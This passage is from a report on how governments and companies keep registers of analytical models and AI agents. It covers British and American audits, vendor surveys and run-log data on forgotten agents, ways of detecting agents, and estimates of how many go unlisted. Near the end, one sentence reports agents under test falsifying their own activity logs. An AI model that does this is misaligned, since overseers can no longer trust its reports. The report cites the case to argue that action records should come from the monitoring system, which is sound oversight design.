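The British government has published lists of its most important models since 2013, and a 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Each country's national auditor later examined these lists. Neither auditor had built the lists or had a project to defend, which makes their findings more reliable than the companies' own accounts. But both mainly checked what was on the lists, so they learned much less about what was missing.

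### Britain's lists of business-critical models

In 2012 the UK government cancelled its competition to choose a train operator for the West Coast Main Line, partly because errors in models had led officials to give bidders incorrect information. Nick Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, then led a review of how departments check the models they use for estimates such as future pension spending.

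For HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), usually called the Macpherson review, departments listed every model they considered business-critical. They had to ask whether each model drove important funding decisions, whether their business plan depended on it, and whether an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. They also had to include models from their arm's-length bodies, such as regulators and executive agencies. Departments listed just under 500 models in total, and some small departments reported none.

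The count left out models that departments had used but did not expect to use again, much as Knight Capital's reviews left out unused code.

The review recommended that each model have one senior owner throughout its life, with a clear handover whenever the owner changed. It was much less firm about publishing the lists, suggesting that the head of each department "may wish to confirm" that an up-to-date list existed and that the public could see it. The review also noted that when the government reorganises its departments, a model can end up in a different one, whose staff may find it hard to trace how it developed. The company accounts hardly mention this problem.

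In the summer of 2014, 19 organisations rated their own progress for HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models* (2015). Some 74 per cent gave themselves one of the top two of five ratings on lists and annual statements, but only 53 per cent did so on model owners, the lowest result for any recommendation. Nearly all the organisations had named owners by then, but not all the owners were satisfied that their models had been properly checked.

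### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) is a more independent test. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 17 departments in 2021, and all replied. Every department had a register, and the registers together listed 962 business-critical models.

That is nearly twice the 2013 total, even though the new count left out arm's-length bodies. Departments may have built more models, listed ones they had missed before or applied the criteria more loosely, so the totals can't show whether the registers had become more complete. The Ministry of Defence went from about 55 models to 189, while the health department fell from about 65 to 35, perhaps because the new count excluded its public bodies.

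Some departments maintained their internal registers well. The education department told the auditors that its analysts updated theirs almost continuously, and the business department asked its analysts for information every month. But only nine of the 17 departments had republished their public lists since 2013, and only four since January 2017. The Treasury, which had run the original review, was among the eight that had not republished. The Cabinet Office (2014) promised that its list "will be updated regularly", but the web page shows no update since the day it appeared.

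To see how much the public could find out, the auditors searched for published information about a sample of 75 models, every fourth one on four departments' registers. They found nothing about 45 of them. This was a fair test of openness, but it couldn't detect models missing from the registers. The count of 962 also came from the departments' own answers, and the auditors do not describe any search for unlisted models.

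The auditors also studied 12 cases closely, each covering a single model or a group of related ones. Ten used Excel for at least part of the work, so much of this evidence concerns ordinary spreadsheets. The auditors interviewed a senior owner in every case. Many of the models had enough documentation for another qualified person to take over, but few had comprehensive written succession plans. In some cases, only one analyst was fully trained to run the model. Some technical guides were missing or out of date, and departments could not always produce an agreed statement of what a model was for.

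A model can therefore have an owner on the register and still depend on one person's memory, much as Hobart's race distances depended on what the track staff knew. The analyst who understood the model could leave while the senior owner stayed in the job for years. This suggests that a register of AI agents should name both the person accountable for an agent and the person who can explain it, if they are different people.

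The National Audit Office could not identify any single body responsible for modelling standards across government. In 2015 the Treasury had published the Aqua Book, a guide to good analysis that includes advice on looking after models, but it did not consider itself responsible for maintaining the guide. The working group that wrote the guide said it was not responsible for deciding when to review it.

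### After the British audit

The business department, then called BEIS, produced a list dated 30 March 2022, about two months after the audit, and cited the audit on the web page (BEIS, 2022). In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* of August 2022, the government accepted a parliamentary committee's recommendation to set clear principles for publishing registers.

The principles were published in October 2023. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) states that departments and arm's-length bodies should publish their lists at least once a year. That wording is firmer than "may wish to confirm", but a footnote defines "should" as a recommendation. Each body still sets its own threshold for which models are critical. It can leave a model off the published list if its director of analysis agrees and someone records the reason.

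The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2023 that it regularly updates its list as it retires old models and brings new ones into service. The removals are a good sign, because somebody must be checking whether the old entries are still needed. But one well-kept list does not show how many other departments follow the advice.

### Britain's register of algorithms

Britain has a separate public register for chatbots and software that helps decide individual cases, which the lists of models were not designed to cover. Each record in this register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, describes one algorithmic tool. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, ministers announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. Other public bodies are encouraged to. The guidance allows exemptions where a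 record could, for example, harm law enforcement or help people cheat the system.

The government later gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March 2025. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, departments met the deadline, and the register has 125 records with more on the way.

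A department could meet this commitment without finding all its tools, because it only had to publish records for those it had identified. The commitment also excluded the departments' associated public bodies and anything introduced after March 2025. The 125 records are evidence that a deadline can get departments to publish records of the tools they know about, but not that they know about every tool they use.

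### The American AI inventories

The Advancing American AI Act and the 2020 order require US agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the instructions and collects the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the agencies' inventories for the 2022 financial year.

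GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current or planned AI uses, and three reported none. The review excluded the Defense Department, which was still exempt from the AI inventory requirement when GAO studied generative AI in 2025.

The inventories were supposed to give the stage that each use had reached, and GAO counted the answers:

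| Stage reported | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| In production | 228 |
| Planned | 516 |
| Other, such as "exploratory" | 151 |
| Unknown | 346 |

The stage was unknown for 346 entries, more than were definitely in production. An official reading one of them could not tell whether the AI was running, abandoned or still only an idea. This is a serious gap for finding forgotten systems, since a register is not much help if it doesn't record which systems can still act.

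GAO compared the inventories with the federal instructions. Only five of the 20 agencies had supplied comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) also reports duplicates, and items in two inventories that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. Its comparison could reveal blank fields and repeated entries, but not uses that nobody had submitted.

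OMB has since replaced the original instructions with its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), and the wider policy on federal AI with a 2025 memorandum. It published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. The inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in use or being piloted.

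Much of the increase is probably real, because agencies were adopting AI quickly. But better reporting and changes to the instructions could also have raised the total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that AI use is still concentrated in a handful of large agencies. A small agency's short inventory may therefore be accurate, or it may be incomplete because the agency has fewer people to compile it.

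Auditors still find problems with how agencies describe the AI uses they do list. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called on the agency to better classify its "high-impact" uses, which need the strictest safeguards, and to set up an AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). An AI system on an inventory can still escape the controls meant for it if somebody puts it in the wrong category.

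### Whether an agent built by staff would count

If the purchasing clerk had worked for a government department, whether the Monday agent belonged on a register would depend on the country and on what the register counts. The rules do not discuss a case like this, so the answers below are inferences from them.

| Register | What it lists | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| British lists of business-critical models | Methods that produce numerical estimates for important decisions | Almost certainly outside, because it only finds late orders and sends emails |
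| British register of algorithms | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | Probably outside, because it writes only to suppliers |
| American AI inventories | Uses of AI, including planned ones | Probably inside, though perhaps without an entry of its own |

The American rules have the widest scope, but individual agents may still be missing from the reports. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI. If staff build agents inside such a product, the agency might report the product without saying how many agents run on it or who made them.

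Counting by use case causes a similar difficulty. GAO describes a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. "Chasing late deliveries" could be one use case whether the department had one agent for it or 50. The entry would still be accurate after the clerk left, or after 49 of the agents had lost their owners. The public can learn from an inventory of use cases what a government does with AI, but an administrator who wants to switch off an orphaned agent needs to know which agent it is and which credentials it holds.

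### Weak enforcement or unclear definitions

Weak enforcement is the better explanation for Britain's outdated public lists. The departments already had registers and had settled on their own definitions, so confusion about what to include can't explain why so many did not publish. They had little reason to publish, since the 2013 recommendation was optional and nobody was responsible for following it up. The business department's quick publication after the audit fits this, although it is only one case and may already have been planned. But all 17 departments kept an internal register without much enforcement, presumably because they found it useful.

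The American record shows that a legal duty to report is not enough. Agencies had to report every year to a central office, yet 15 of the 20 inventories had faults. Most of the faults GAO described had little to do with the definition of AI, and agencies had misjudged what counts as AI in only two inventories. An agency that has already decided to list a system should be able to say whether it is running, and a central office could return the form if that field is blank.

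Unclear definitions probably matter more than these findings suggest. The National Audit Office estimated that British departments used at least six definitions of a business-critical model, and Washington Technology quotes GAO as saying that definitions of AI vary even within government. When an official wrongly decides that a tool is not AI, the tool never reaches the inventory, so an auditor who reads the inventory can notice only tools that were wrongly included. The audits were therefore much better at detecting careless reporting than confusion about what to report.

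The British auditors accepted that departments need definitions suited to their work. A threshold that makes sense for defence spending would exclude nearly everything in a small department, so a single definition would not necessarily be an improvement. It would help more if each department wrote down what it had decided to leave out. Under the 2023 guidance, departments are meant to do this for models missing from the published lists.

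Stricter enforcement or a better definition would not help with a system that the person filling in the form has never heard of. To find such systems, an auditor would have to start somewhere other than the register. The Treasury regularly receives figures from departments' models without seeing the models. An auditor could pick 50 of those figures, trace each one to the file that produced it, and check whether the file is on the department's list. AI agents may produce no figure that anyone reads, so for them the auditor could start from the accounts and keys that the agents use.

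## Surveys and platform data on forgotten AI agents

National auditors examined government lists of models and AI systems, but much of the evidence on AI agents in companies comes from surveys and security firms. In the surveys, IT and security staff describe their own organisations, so they can report only what they know or believe. The security firms can read the settings and run logs of their customers' agents. Run logs show what an agent did, but not whether anyone remembers it. Companies that sell software for controlling agents paid for or produced most of the figures below.

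### Staff who keep finding agents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), its report on the survey, says 68 per cent had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, which roughly means being able to see which agents the organisation has. Yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. If everyone answered both questions, at least half had high confidence in their visibility and had also found unknown agents, because 68 and 82 per cent add up to 150.

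The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82 per cent of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The survey supports a weaker claim, that these enterprises had found agents they previously didn't know about. Others probably remain, but a survey of past discoveries can't show how many. The percentage also counts a company that found one stray agent among a thousand the same as a company that found hundreds.

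An unregistered agent may still have an attentive owner, as the purchasing clerk's agent did at first. The 82 per cent is therefore the share of respondents who had come across unregistered agents. Some of those agents may also have been orphaned or had an outdated purpose.

The survey defined agents broadly. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for the survey's sponsor, describes the discoveries as "at least one AI agent or autonomous workflow". The most common location, mentioned by 51 per cent of respondents, was an internal automation or scripting environment. Companies have run ordinary scripts there for decades, so some of the discoveries may have involved no AI.

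*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) calls a hidden spreadsheet macro "annoying" and a hidden agent connected to internal systems "something else entirely". An agent can do more without help, but EuSpRIG's list includes many spreadsheet failures that were much worse than annoying.

The respondents reported more care at the start of an agent's life than at the end. Fifty-nine per cent of organisations clearly documented what their agents were for, and 68 per cent reviewed agents' permissions. Only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they retired them fully. The 79 per cent without a formal process do not necessarily leave old agents running, since a company with three agents may manage well without one. The low confidence is more worrying because it concerns whether agents are fully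 retired.

### Who answers for an agent's access

The Cloud Security Alliance also asked 228 IT and security professionals who decides how agents sign in and what they can access. Its report, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), says 28 per cent named security, 21 per cent development or engineering, 19 per cent IT, and 9 per cent the team that manages identities and access. The Alliance concluded that no single team owns agents' access. Help Net Security made a stronger claim in its headline, "Who owns AI agent access? At most companies, nobody knows".

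The percentages don't support that headline. If each person could choose only one answer, at least 77 per cent named a department. Different companies had given the job to different departments, but each company could still have had someone responsible for it. When asked who is responsible after an agent does something unwanted, only 15 per cent were unsure.

Making a department responsible for agents doesn't give each agent an owner. The security department could set the rules for every agent's credentials without ever having heard of the Monday emails. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), comes closer to measuring orphaned agents. Only 15 per cent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34 per cent, was that between 26 and 50 per cent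 of their agents had one.

These shares are probably estimates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the same organisations used four or more platforms to build or run agents. To calculate the share of agents with owners, an organisation would have to combine the records from all its platforms and add any agents that run elsewhere.

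The survey of 228 people also suggests how many organisations have agents that could outlast their authors. Forty-three per cent let agents use shared service accounts, which are software accounts that belong to no particular person. Thirty-one per cent let agents work under a human user's identity, and many organisations do both. Agents on shared accounts are more likely to keep their access after their authors leave.

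### Who paid and who answered

Each of the Alliance's surveys had a sponsor that sells products for controlling what agents or other software can access. The sponsor paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

| Sponsor | Responses | When | A result that bears on forgotten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | 285 | September–October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time register of agents |
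| Zenity | 445 | September and November 2025 | 15% say that more than three-quarters of their agents have an owner |
| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 82% found unknown agents in the past year |
| Aembit | 228 | January 2026 | 15% are unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted |

A sponsor's interest can affect which questions people are asked and which answers get publicised, though it doesn't make the answers false. The announcement of the Strata survey, for example, gave only the 21 per cent with a real-time register. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that another 32 per cent kept a register that was not updated in real time, so more than half had some kind of register. Only 8 per cent neither had one nor reported planning one within a year. And only 40 per cent of the organisations had agents in production, so some of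 those without a register may have had little to record.

Some of the registers may be spreadsheets. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI*, Danny Brickman says too many organisations still govern software's credentials "with spreadsheets". Brickman is the chief executive of Oasis Security, which sponsored another survey.

In announcing the four surveys, the Alliance describes the respondents as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, but doesn't explain how it recruited them. For an earlier survey, it published an open invitation, *Open Survey on Identity Security*, that offered a drone among its prizes. If it recruited the same way for the later surveys, people already worried about agents may have been more likely to reply. Several respondents could also have worked for the same company. With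 a random sample of 418 organisations, the 82 per cent would be accurate to within about four percentage points, but that calculation doesn't apply to volunteers.

The surveys also differ on how common agents are. In autumn 2025, 40 per cent of Strata's respondents had agents in production, and in January 2026, 85 per cent of Aembit's did. Probably either the two surveys reached different kinds of people or the respondents counted different things. Companies were adopting agents quickly, but the share is unlikely to have doubled in three or four months. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) acknowledged that the numbers of agents in the Strata survey reflected confusion about what an autonomous agent is.

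Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins and access, is more open about recruitment. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the research firm Apprize360 recruited 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Ninety per cent of the executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52 per cent of the workers had used an AI tool without approval. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same companies. Someone who pastes an email into an unapproved chatbot leaves nothing running afterwards, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence about forgotten agents. Even Okta's question about agents gave Microsoft Copilot as an example, and many people use Copilot only as an assistant that responds when asked.

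### What the run logs show

Arrakis Security, an Israeli start-up, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks for its *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days and 44 per cent had not run in the past 180, so more than half of the dormant agents had been idle for about six months or longer. The headline of the company's press release, *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (Hackread, 2026), omits both the 60-day limit and the restriction to enabled agents.

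Someone outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents, which made up nearly one in five of all enabled agents. These agents had a webhook, a web address that starts an agent when it receives a message. The messages needed no digital signature, so the agent could not verify who had sent them. Once started, the agent would have whatever access its stored credentials still allowed.

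Whoever built the agents probably left these triggers open from the start, before the agents fell into disuse. Of all the agents Arrakis examined, 22.9 per cent had at least one unsecured trigger, a share nearly as high as among the dormant agents. Dormancy makes an open trigger more dangerous because nobody expects the agent to run, much as nobody at Knight Capital expected Power Peg to start trading again.

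Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, explains the idle agents by saying that "in most companies nobody owns it" when an agent falls out of use. This is plausible, but a date in a run log can't show whether an agent has an owner. An idle agent's owner might have kept it for later or not bothered to delete it.

Arrakis also has a reason to emphasise the problem, because it sells software that finds agents and monitors their behaviour. It had about 20 employees when it raised $8 million, according to CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed*. A company of that size may have few customers, so one or two with many abandoned agents could account for much of the result.

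Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* uses records from Token's customers and reports that 65.4 per cent of "agentic chatbots" had never been used, although their access remained active. These are chatbots that staff have connected to company systems, such as a custom version of ChatGPT that can look up sales records. They start only when somebody types a request, so an unused one is not a standing delegation. The figure does not cover what Token calls production agents, which can start on a schedule or when a message arrives and are closer to the clerk's agent. Token does not say how many chatbots or customers the percentage is based on. An unused chatbot would also be included even if somebody had made it the day before the count.

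In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares unused chatbots with old service accounts that kept their access after people forgot them. He thinks the chatbots' ownership is often even less clear, because business staff create them without the IT department, as they do with spreadsheets. The person using a chatbot may not know that it has access to the company's sales system.

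Both companies studied organisations that had bought or were trying a product for controlling agents. These organisations may have more abandoned agents than usual, which would explain why they wanted help, or they may be more careful than most and have fewer. Run logs from the companies that operate agent platforms would be a better basis for an estimate, because they cover all the platforms' customers, including those that never bought a security product.

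### Why a quarterly agent can look dormant

Arrakis measured idleness from each agent's last recorded run. Pogorelec notes that some agents run only monthly or quarterly, so a long gap may not mean an agent has been forgotten.

Suppose an agent prepares a tax summary every 91 days. For 60 days after each run it counts as active. For the next 31 days it counts as dormant, although it is working exactly as intended. If an agent runs every *T* days and the test allows *w* days without a run, with *T* longer than *w*, the share of the time that a healthy agent looks dormant is:

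1 − *w*/*T*

| How often the agent runs | Time it looks dormant under a 60-day test | Time it looks dormant under a 180-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0% | 0% |
| Quarterly | 34% | 0% |
| Yearly | 84% | 51% |

Quarterly schedules can't explain the whole Arrakis result, because no quarterly agent would go 180 days without running, and 44 per cent did. Even if every agent ran quarterly, with start dates spread evenly over the year, only about 34 per cent would look dormant on a typical day. But many quarterly jobs run at about the same time, so a survey just before the end of a quarter could count nearly all of them as dormant.

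Some of that 44 per cent could be agents that run once a year or wait for a rare event. An agent that warns the purchasing department when a supplier goes bankrupt might not run for years, and the department might still want it. An agent would also look dormant if the system failed to record its runs.

Trials are another likely explanation. If a department makes ten agents a month, tries each one for a week and never deletes any, then after a year about four-fifths of its agents will not have run in the past 60 days, even though the department hasn't lost anything it needs. As with a shared drive full of old spreadsheets, a high share of dormant agents mainly shows that people don't clean up. The leftover credentials are a risk whether or not anyone still needs the agents.

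A dormancy test also misses forgotten agents that are still running. The clerk's agent runs every Monday, so the test would never flag it. The test does find abandoned trials, but those may never run again.

### Confidence and discoveries

The gap between the 68 per cent who claimed strong visibility and the 82 per cent who had found unknown agents resembles the overconfidence of Panko's students about their spreadsheets. But the researchers could check each student's spreadsheet against a known answer, whereas the Alliance didn't know how many agents each organisation had, so it couldn't tell whose confidence was justified.

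The number of unknown agents that companies find also depends on how hard they look. One company with 200 agents might know about 190 and find the other ten in a search, while another with 200 might know about only 50 and never search. Only the first would report having found unknown agents, although it has far better visibility. Some respondents may have been confident because they had recently searched and found the agents they were missing.

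In *The Shadow AI Agent Problem*, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that many organisations see enough to manage their agents day to day, but not enough to be sure they know about all of them. Similarly, Apelblat says in Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) that many security leaders first answer that they have visibility, then realise during the conversation that they were thinking of approved agents, not the ones employees had built for themselves. If so, a respondent could honestly claim strong visibility and still keep finding agents.

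Real overconfidence may also play a part. A security team can't count the agents it has missed, and it might take each one it finds as a sign that its methods work, much as the students may have done with the errors they fixed. This is an inference from the spreadsheet experiments. Researchers could test it by asking security teams, before a thorough search, how many agents they expect to find, then comparing the estimates with the results.

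In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, even among security chiefs who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, about 80 per cent were highly concerned about agents having too much access.

### Harm and useful work

Several surveys asked whether agents had caused security incidents, and the results varied widely. In the Token survey, 65 per cent reported at least one incident in the past year involving an agent or an autonomous workflow. In the Zenity survey, 47 per cent did. In *The agent security gap*, a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 18 per cent of companies had experienced a confirmed incident, and another 36 per cent had caught a problem before it did any harm.

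Differences in what people count as an incident probably explain much of this. Respondents to the Token survey may have included close calls, but Simko reports that none said an incident had no material impact. That is surprising among about 270 people, especially as VentureBeat's respondents reported twice as many near misses as confirmed incidents. It would be unwise to quote either figure as the rate at which agents do harm without knowing what each group counted as an incident.

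These incident rates also don't separate forgotten agents from those that people use every day. A busy agent with an attentive owner can leak data too, and has more opportunities to do so than one that never runs. The surveys therefore don't show how many forgotten agents do harm, or whether they do more or less harm than other agents.

The number of forgotten agents that still do useful work is equally uncertain. An orphaned agent might match invoices to deliveries every night for an accounts department that assumes the main accounting system does it. In the Arrakis figures, only 24 per cent of enabled agents had run in the past 60 days, which puts a rough limit on how common such agents could be among its customers. Those active agents include some with conscientious owners, some like the clerk's, and perhaps some that a department would badly miss. To tell them apart, somebody would have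 to match each agent's runs to a current owner and then ask the people who receive its work whether they still need it.

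## Finding AI agents and giving them owners

An organisation has to find an agent before it can check whether the agent has an owner. It can ask staff to declare their agents, scan its systems for them, or refuse to let an agent run until somebody registers it. These methods miss different agents, so comparing the results of two gives the organisation a rough idea of how many agents it still hasn't found.

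### Asking staff

The companies that registered their spreadsheets mostly asked managers. For agents, an organisation would need to ask everyone, because an employee can set one up without telling a manager. The spreadsheet projects suggest a procedure, though this is an inference and not a tested method for agents:

1. Describe in everyday terms what people should declare, such as anything that sends messages or changes records while they are away from their desks. The purchasing clerk might think of the Monday emails as "reminders" and not recognise the term "AI agent".
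2. Ask only what the agent is for, what starts it and which systems it can reach, so that the form takes a few minutes.
3. Ask people which automatic messages and reports they receive, because a recipient may still be there after the author has left.
4. Check for agents that two teams each expected the other to declare.

Some people will not disclose the agents they run. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study in which 61 per cent of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 44 per cent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Much of that was probably ordinary chatbot use, but an employee who expects a reprimand has the same reason to hide an agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that heavy rules lead people to hide their agents, and they want registering an agent to be easier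 than avoiding registration.

Even if everyone answered honestly, the form would miss some agents, because people forget what they have set up and those who have left don't get the form. The clerk could have declared the Monday agent in February but not in April.

### Scanning platforms, computers and credentials

The easiest way to scan for agents is to read the lists that agent platforms already keep. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a Microsoft register that brings together agents from Microsoft's own products and, in a preview version, from Amazon's and Google's clouds. The register holds much more detail about some agents than others, depending on where they come from.

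Activity records can reveal agents that are missing from a register. *AI Trust OS* (2026) sets out a scan that works as follows:

1. On a schedule, the scanning software connects to the services that store activity records and fetches those made since the last scan.
2. It compares the system named in each record with the register.
3. If the system has no entry, the software creates one, marks it "pending review" and flags it as needing an owner and a risk rating.
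4. It gives an administrator the task of reviewing the entry.
5. It keeps a record of the scan, even when it finds nothing new.

This makes someone responsible for acting on a discovery, which a one-off report may not do. But it can only find agents whose activity reaches those services, so it may miss a home-made script that sends its records nowhere.

Canale and Soulis built a detector to find such scripts on Windows computers. A script's behaviour is not enough to identify it as an agent, because many ordinary programs also connect to a remote service and run commands. They tested the detector on one workstation, running 12 artificial agents alongside harmless programs. Some of the harmless programs were copies of the agents that connected to a service without AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of these copies. The detector, which also tries to identify the service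 a program connects to, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs.

The detector had more trouble with agents that run only occasionally, and detected one of these in about one scan in three. Ten scans would leave less than a 2 per cent chance of missing it if they were independent, but scans and agents both tend to run at regular times. The detector runs every hour, and for some AI providers the evidence of a connection lasts only one to five minutes. If it always scanned at half past and the clerk's agent always finished by five past eight, a year of scans might never catch the agent running. The detector might still find it from settings left on the computer. It would find nothing if the agent ran in the cloud, which Canale and Soulis did not try to cover.

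An agent's credentials are easier to find than the agent itself because they remain in place between runs. An administrator who lists every key to the purchasing mailbox would find the clerk's key on any day. For a first search, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends establishing which software identities exist, what they can actually reach and who owns them. It suggests starting with source code, where 57 per cent of exposed secrets originate, and the systems that build software, where 26 per cent do.

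A list of keys also includes those of ordinary software, so somebody has to work out which belong to agents. An agent that uses a person's own account may not appear separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that agents often act in ways that other systems can't distinguish from their users. If an agent sent emails from a purchasing clerk's account at eight o'clock on Monday, the log would show the clerk sending them, and this would look like normal work.

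### Making registration a condition of running

A register could also control which agents may run. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, July 2026) proposes a design in which every agent starts as a draft and has to qualify for promotion.

| State | How an agent gets there | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Somebody registers it | Run in development only |
| Approved | It passes tests of accuracy, helpfulness, speed and harm | Run in a limited trial |
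| Published | It keeps passing, and a person signs off | Do real work, and appear when other agents search the register |
| Deprecated | Its scores fall, a better version replaces it or its tests are overdue | Continue for a limited period, with a warning to users |
| Retired | The period ends and nobody is using it | Nothing, though its test history remains |

Kang and Wang tried this with six agents that answered questions about employment. Four reached the "published" state. The other two stayed at "approved" because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, where 0.70 was required. One of these two had also scored 0.80 for correctness in an earlier test that required 0.90, yet the results list this as a pass. The trial was small and meant to show that the mechanism works. Kang and Wang only simulated the later steps, for example by changing dates to test the check for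 overdue agents.

The design would probably not have stopped the clerk's agent. The design hides unpublished agents from other agents that search the register, but the clerk's agent starts on a timetable and nobody searches for it. The agent would also have passed the tests, because they measure how well an agent works and don't check whether anyone still wants the work done. Kang and Wang list an owner among the details to record at registration, but their sample entry has no field for an owner or a purpose.

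The organisation can stop an unregistered agent only by withholding something the agent needs. Surapani and colleagues suggest combining easy registration with narrowly limited credentials. The clerk would then have a reason to register the agent, because filling in a short form would provide a key to the mailbox.

Microsoft used this kind of pressure in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), which warned customers that agents registered only through an older interface would stop working unless somebody registered them again. The old interface was due to close from 15 June. Agents built with Microsoft's own tools, such as Copilot Studio, were exempt. A deadline like this should clear out many agents that nobody remembers. It could also stop an orphaned agent that the accounts department relies on, because nobody would know to register it. Microsoft issued the warning six weeks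 before the deadline, so it contains no evidence of how often either happened.

Such a condition doesn't affect agents that already hold keys or run somewhere the organisation doesn't control. Banning unregistered agents without offering an easy alternative may not achieve much either. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study in which prohibiting staff from using their own AI tools left the risk nearly unchanged.

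### Estimating how many agents are on neither list

Suppose staff declare 120 agents, a scan finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. These figures are invented. The scan found 60 of the 120 declared agents, or half. If it also found half of all the agents in the company, the total must be twice 150:

120 × 150 / 60 = 300

The two lists together contain 120 + 150 − 60 = 210 different agents, so about 90 are on neither.

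The method comes from the study of wildlife. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022), a Danish biologist used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. The paper applies it to deaths at work in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers also searched two other registers, they found 246 deaths in total. The exact match was partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, but the inspectorate's own figure was clearly much too low.

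The method suits agents less well than deaths. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions: the population is clearly defined, the lists can be matched reliably, neither list depends on the other, and every case has the same chance of being on a given list. Both the staff who declare agents and the scanner can find an agent on an official platform more easily than a home-made script. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that such differences make two lists dependent even if people compile them separately.

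This makes the estimate too low. The next company, also invented, has 450 agents but produces exactly the same two lists:

| | Agents on official platforms | Home-made scripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually in use | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Declared by staff | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Found by the scan | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| On both lists | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| On neither list | 24 | 216 | 240 |

The formula still gives 300, so the company would think it was missing 90 agents when it was missing 240. The overlap is large because both lists are full of easily found platform agents, which makes the scan look more thorough than it is. Estimating platform agents and scripts separately would correct the error in this example, giving 90 × 90 / 54 = 150 platform agents and 30 × 60 / 6 = 300 scripts. But with only six scripts on both lists, one match more or fewer would change the script estimate considerably.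 No calculation can account for agents that neither method could ever find.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. Gjertsen and colleagues could match people by their national identity numbers, but staff might declare an agent as "supplier reminders" while the scan lists the same agent as a numbered service account. If the company missed ten of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 360. Counting ordinary scripts as agents in the scan would also inflate it.

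The company should therefore compile the lists separately, without showing staff what the scan found, and treat the result as a rough guide. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, it is impossible to tell whether they depend on each other. A list of credentials could be the third source.

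### What an entry should contain

The entry that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fits on one line and lists the agent's owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date. They want the owner to write the purpose, and the agent to have no more access than that purpose requires. They also insist that the record of an agent's actions must come from the system that monitored it, never from the agent. They point to a 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs.

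Surapani and colleagues propose a much longer entry that includes the agent's model, its memory and whether it may create other agents. The last two rows of the table are additions that neither proposal names as a field.

| What to record | Entry for the clerk's agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier, creation date and state | Agent 0417, created in January, active |
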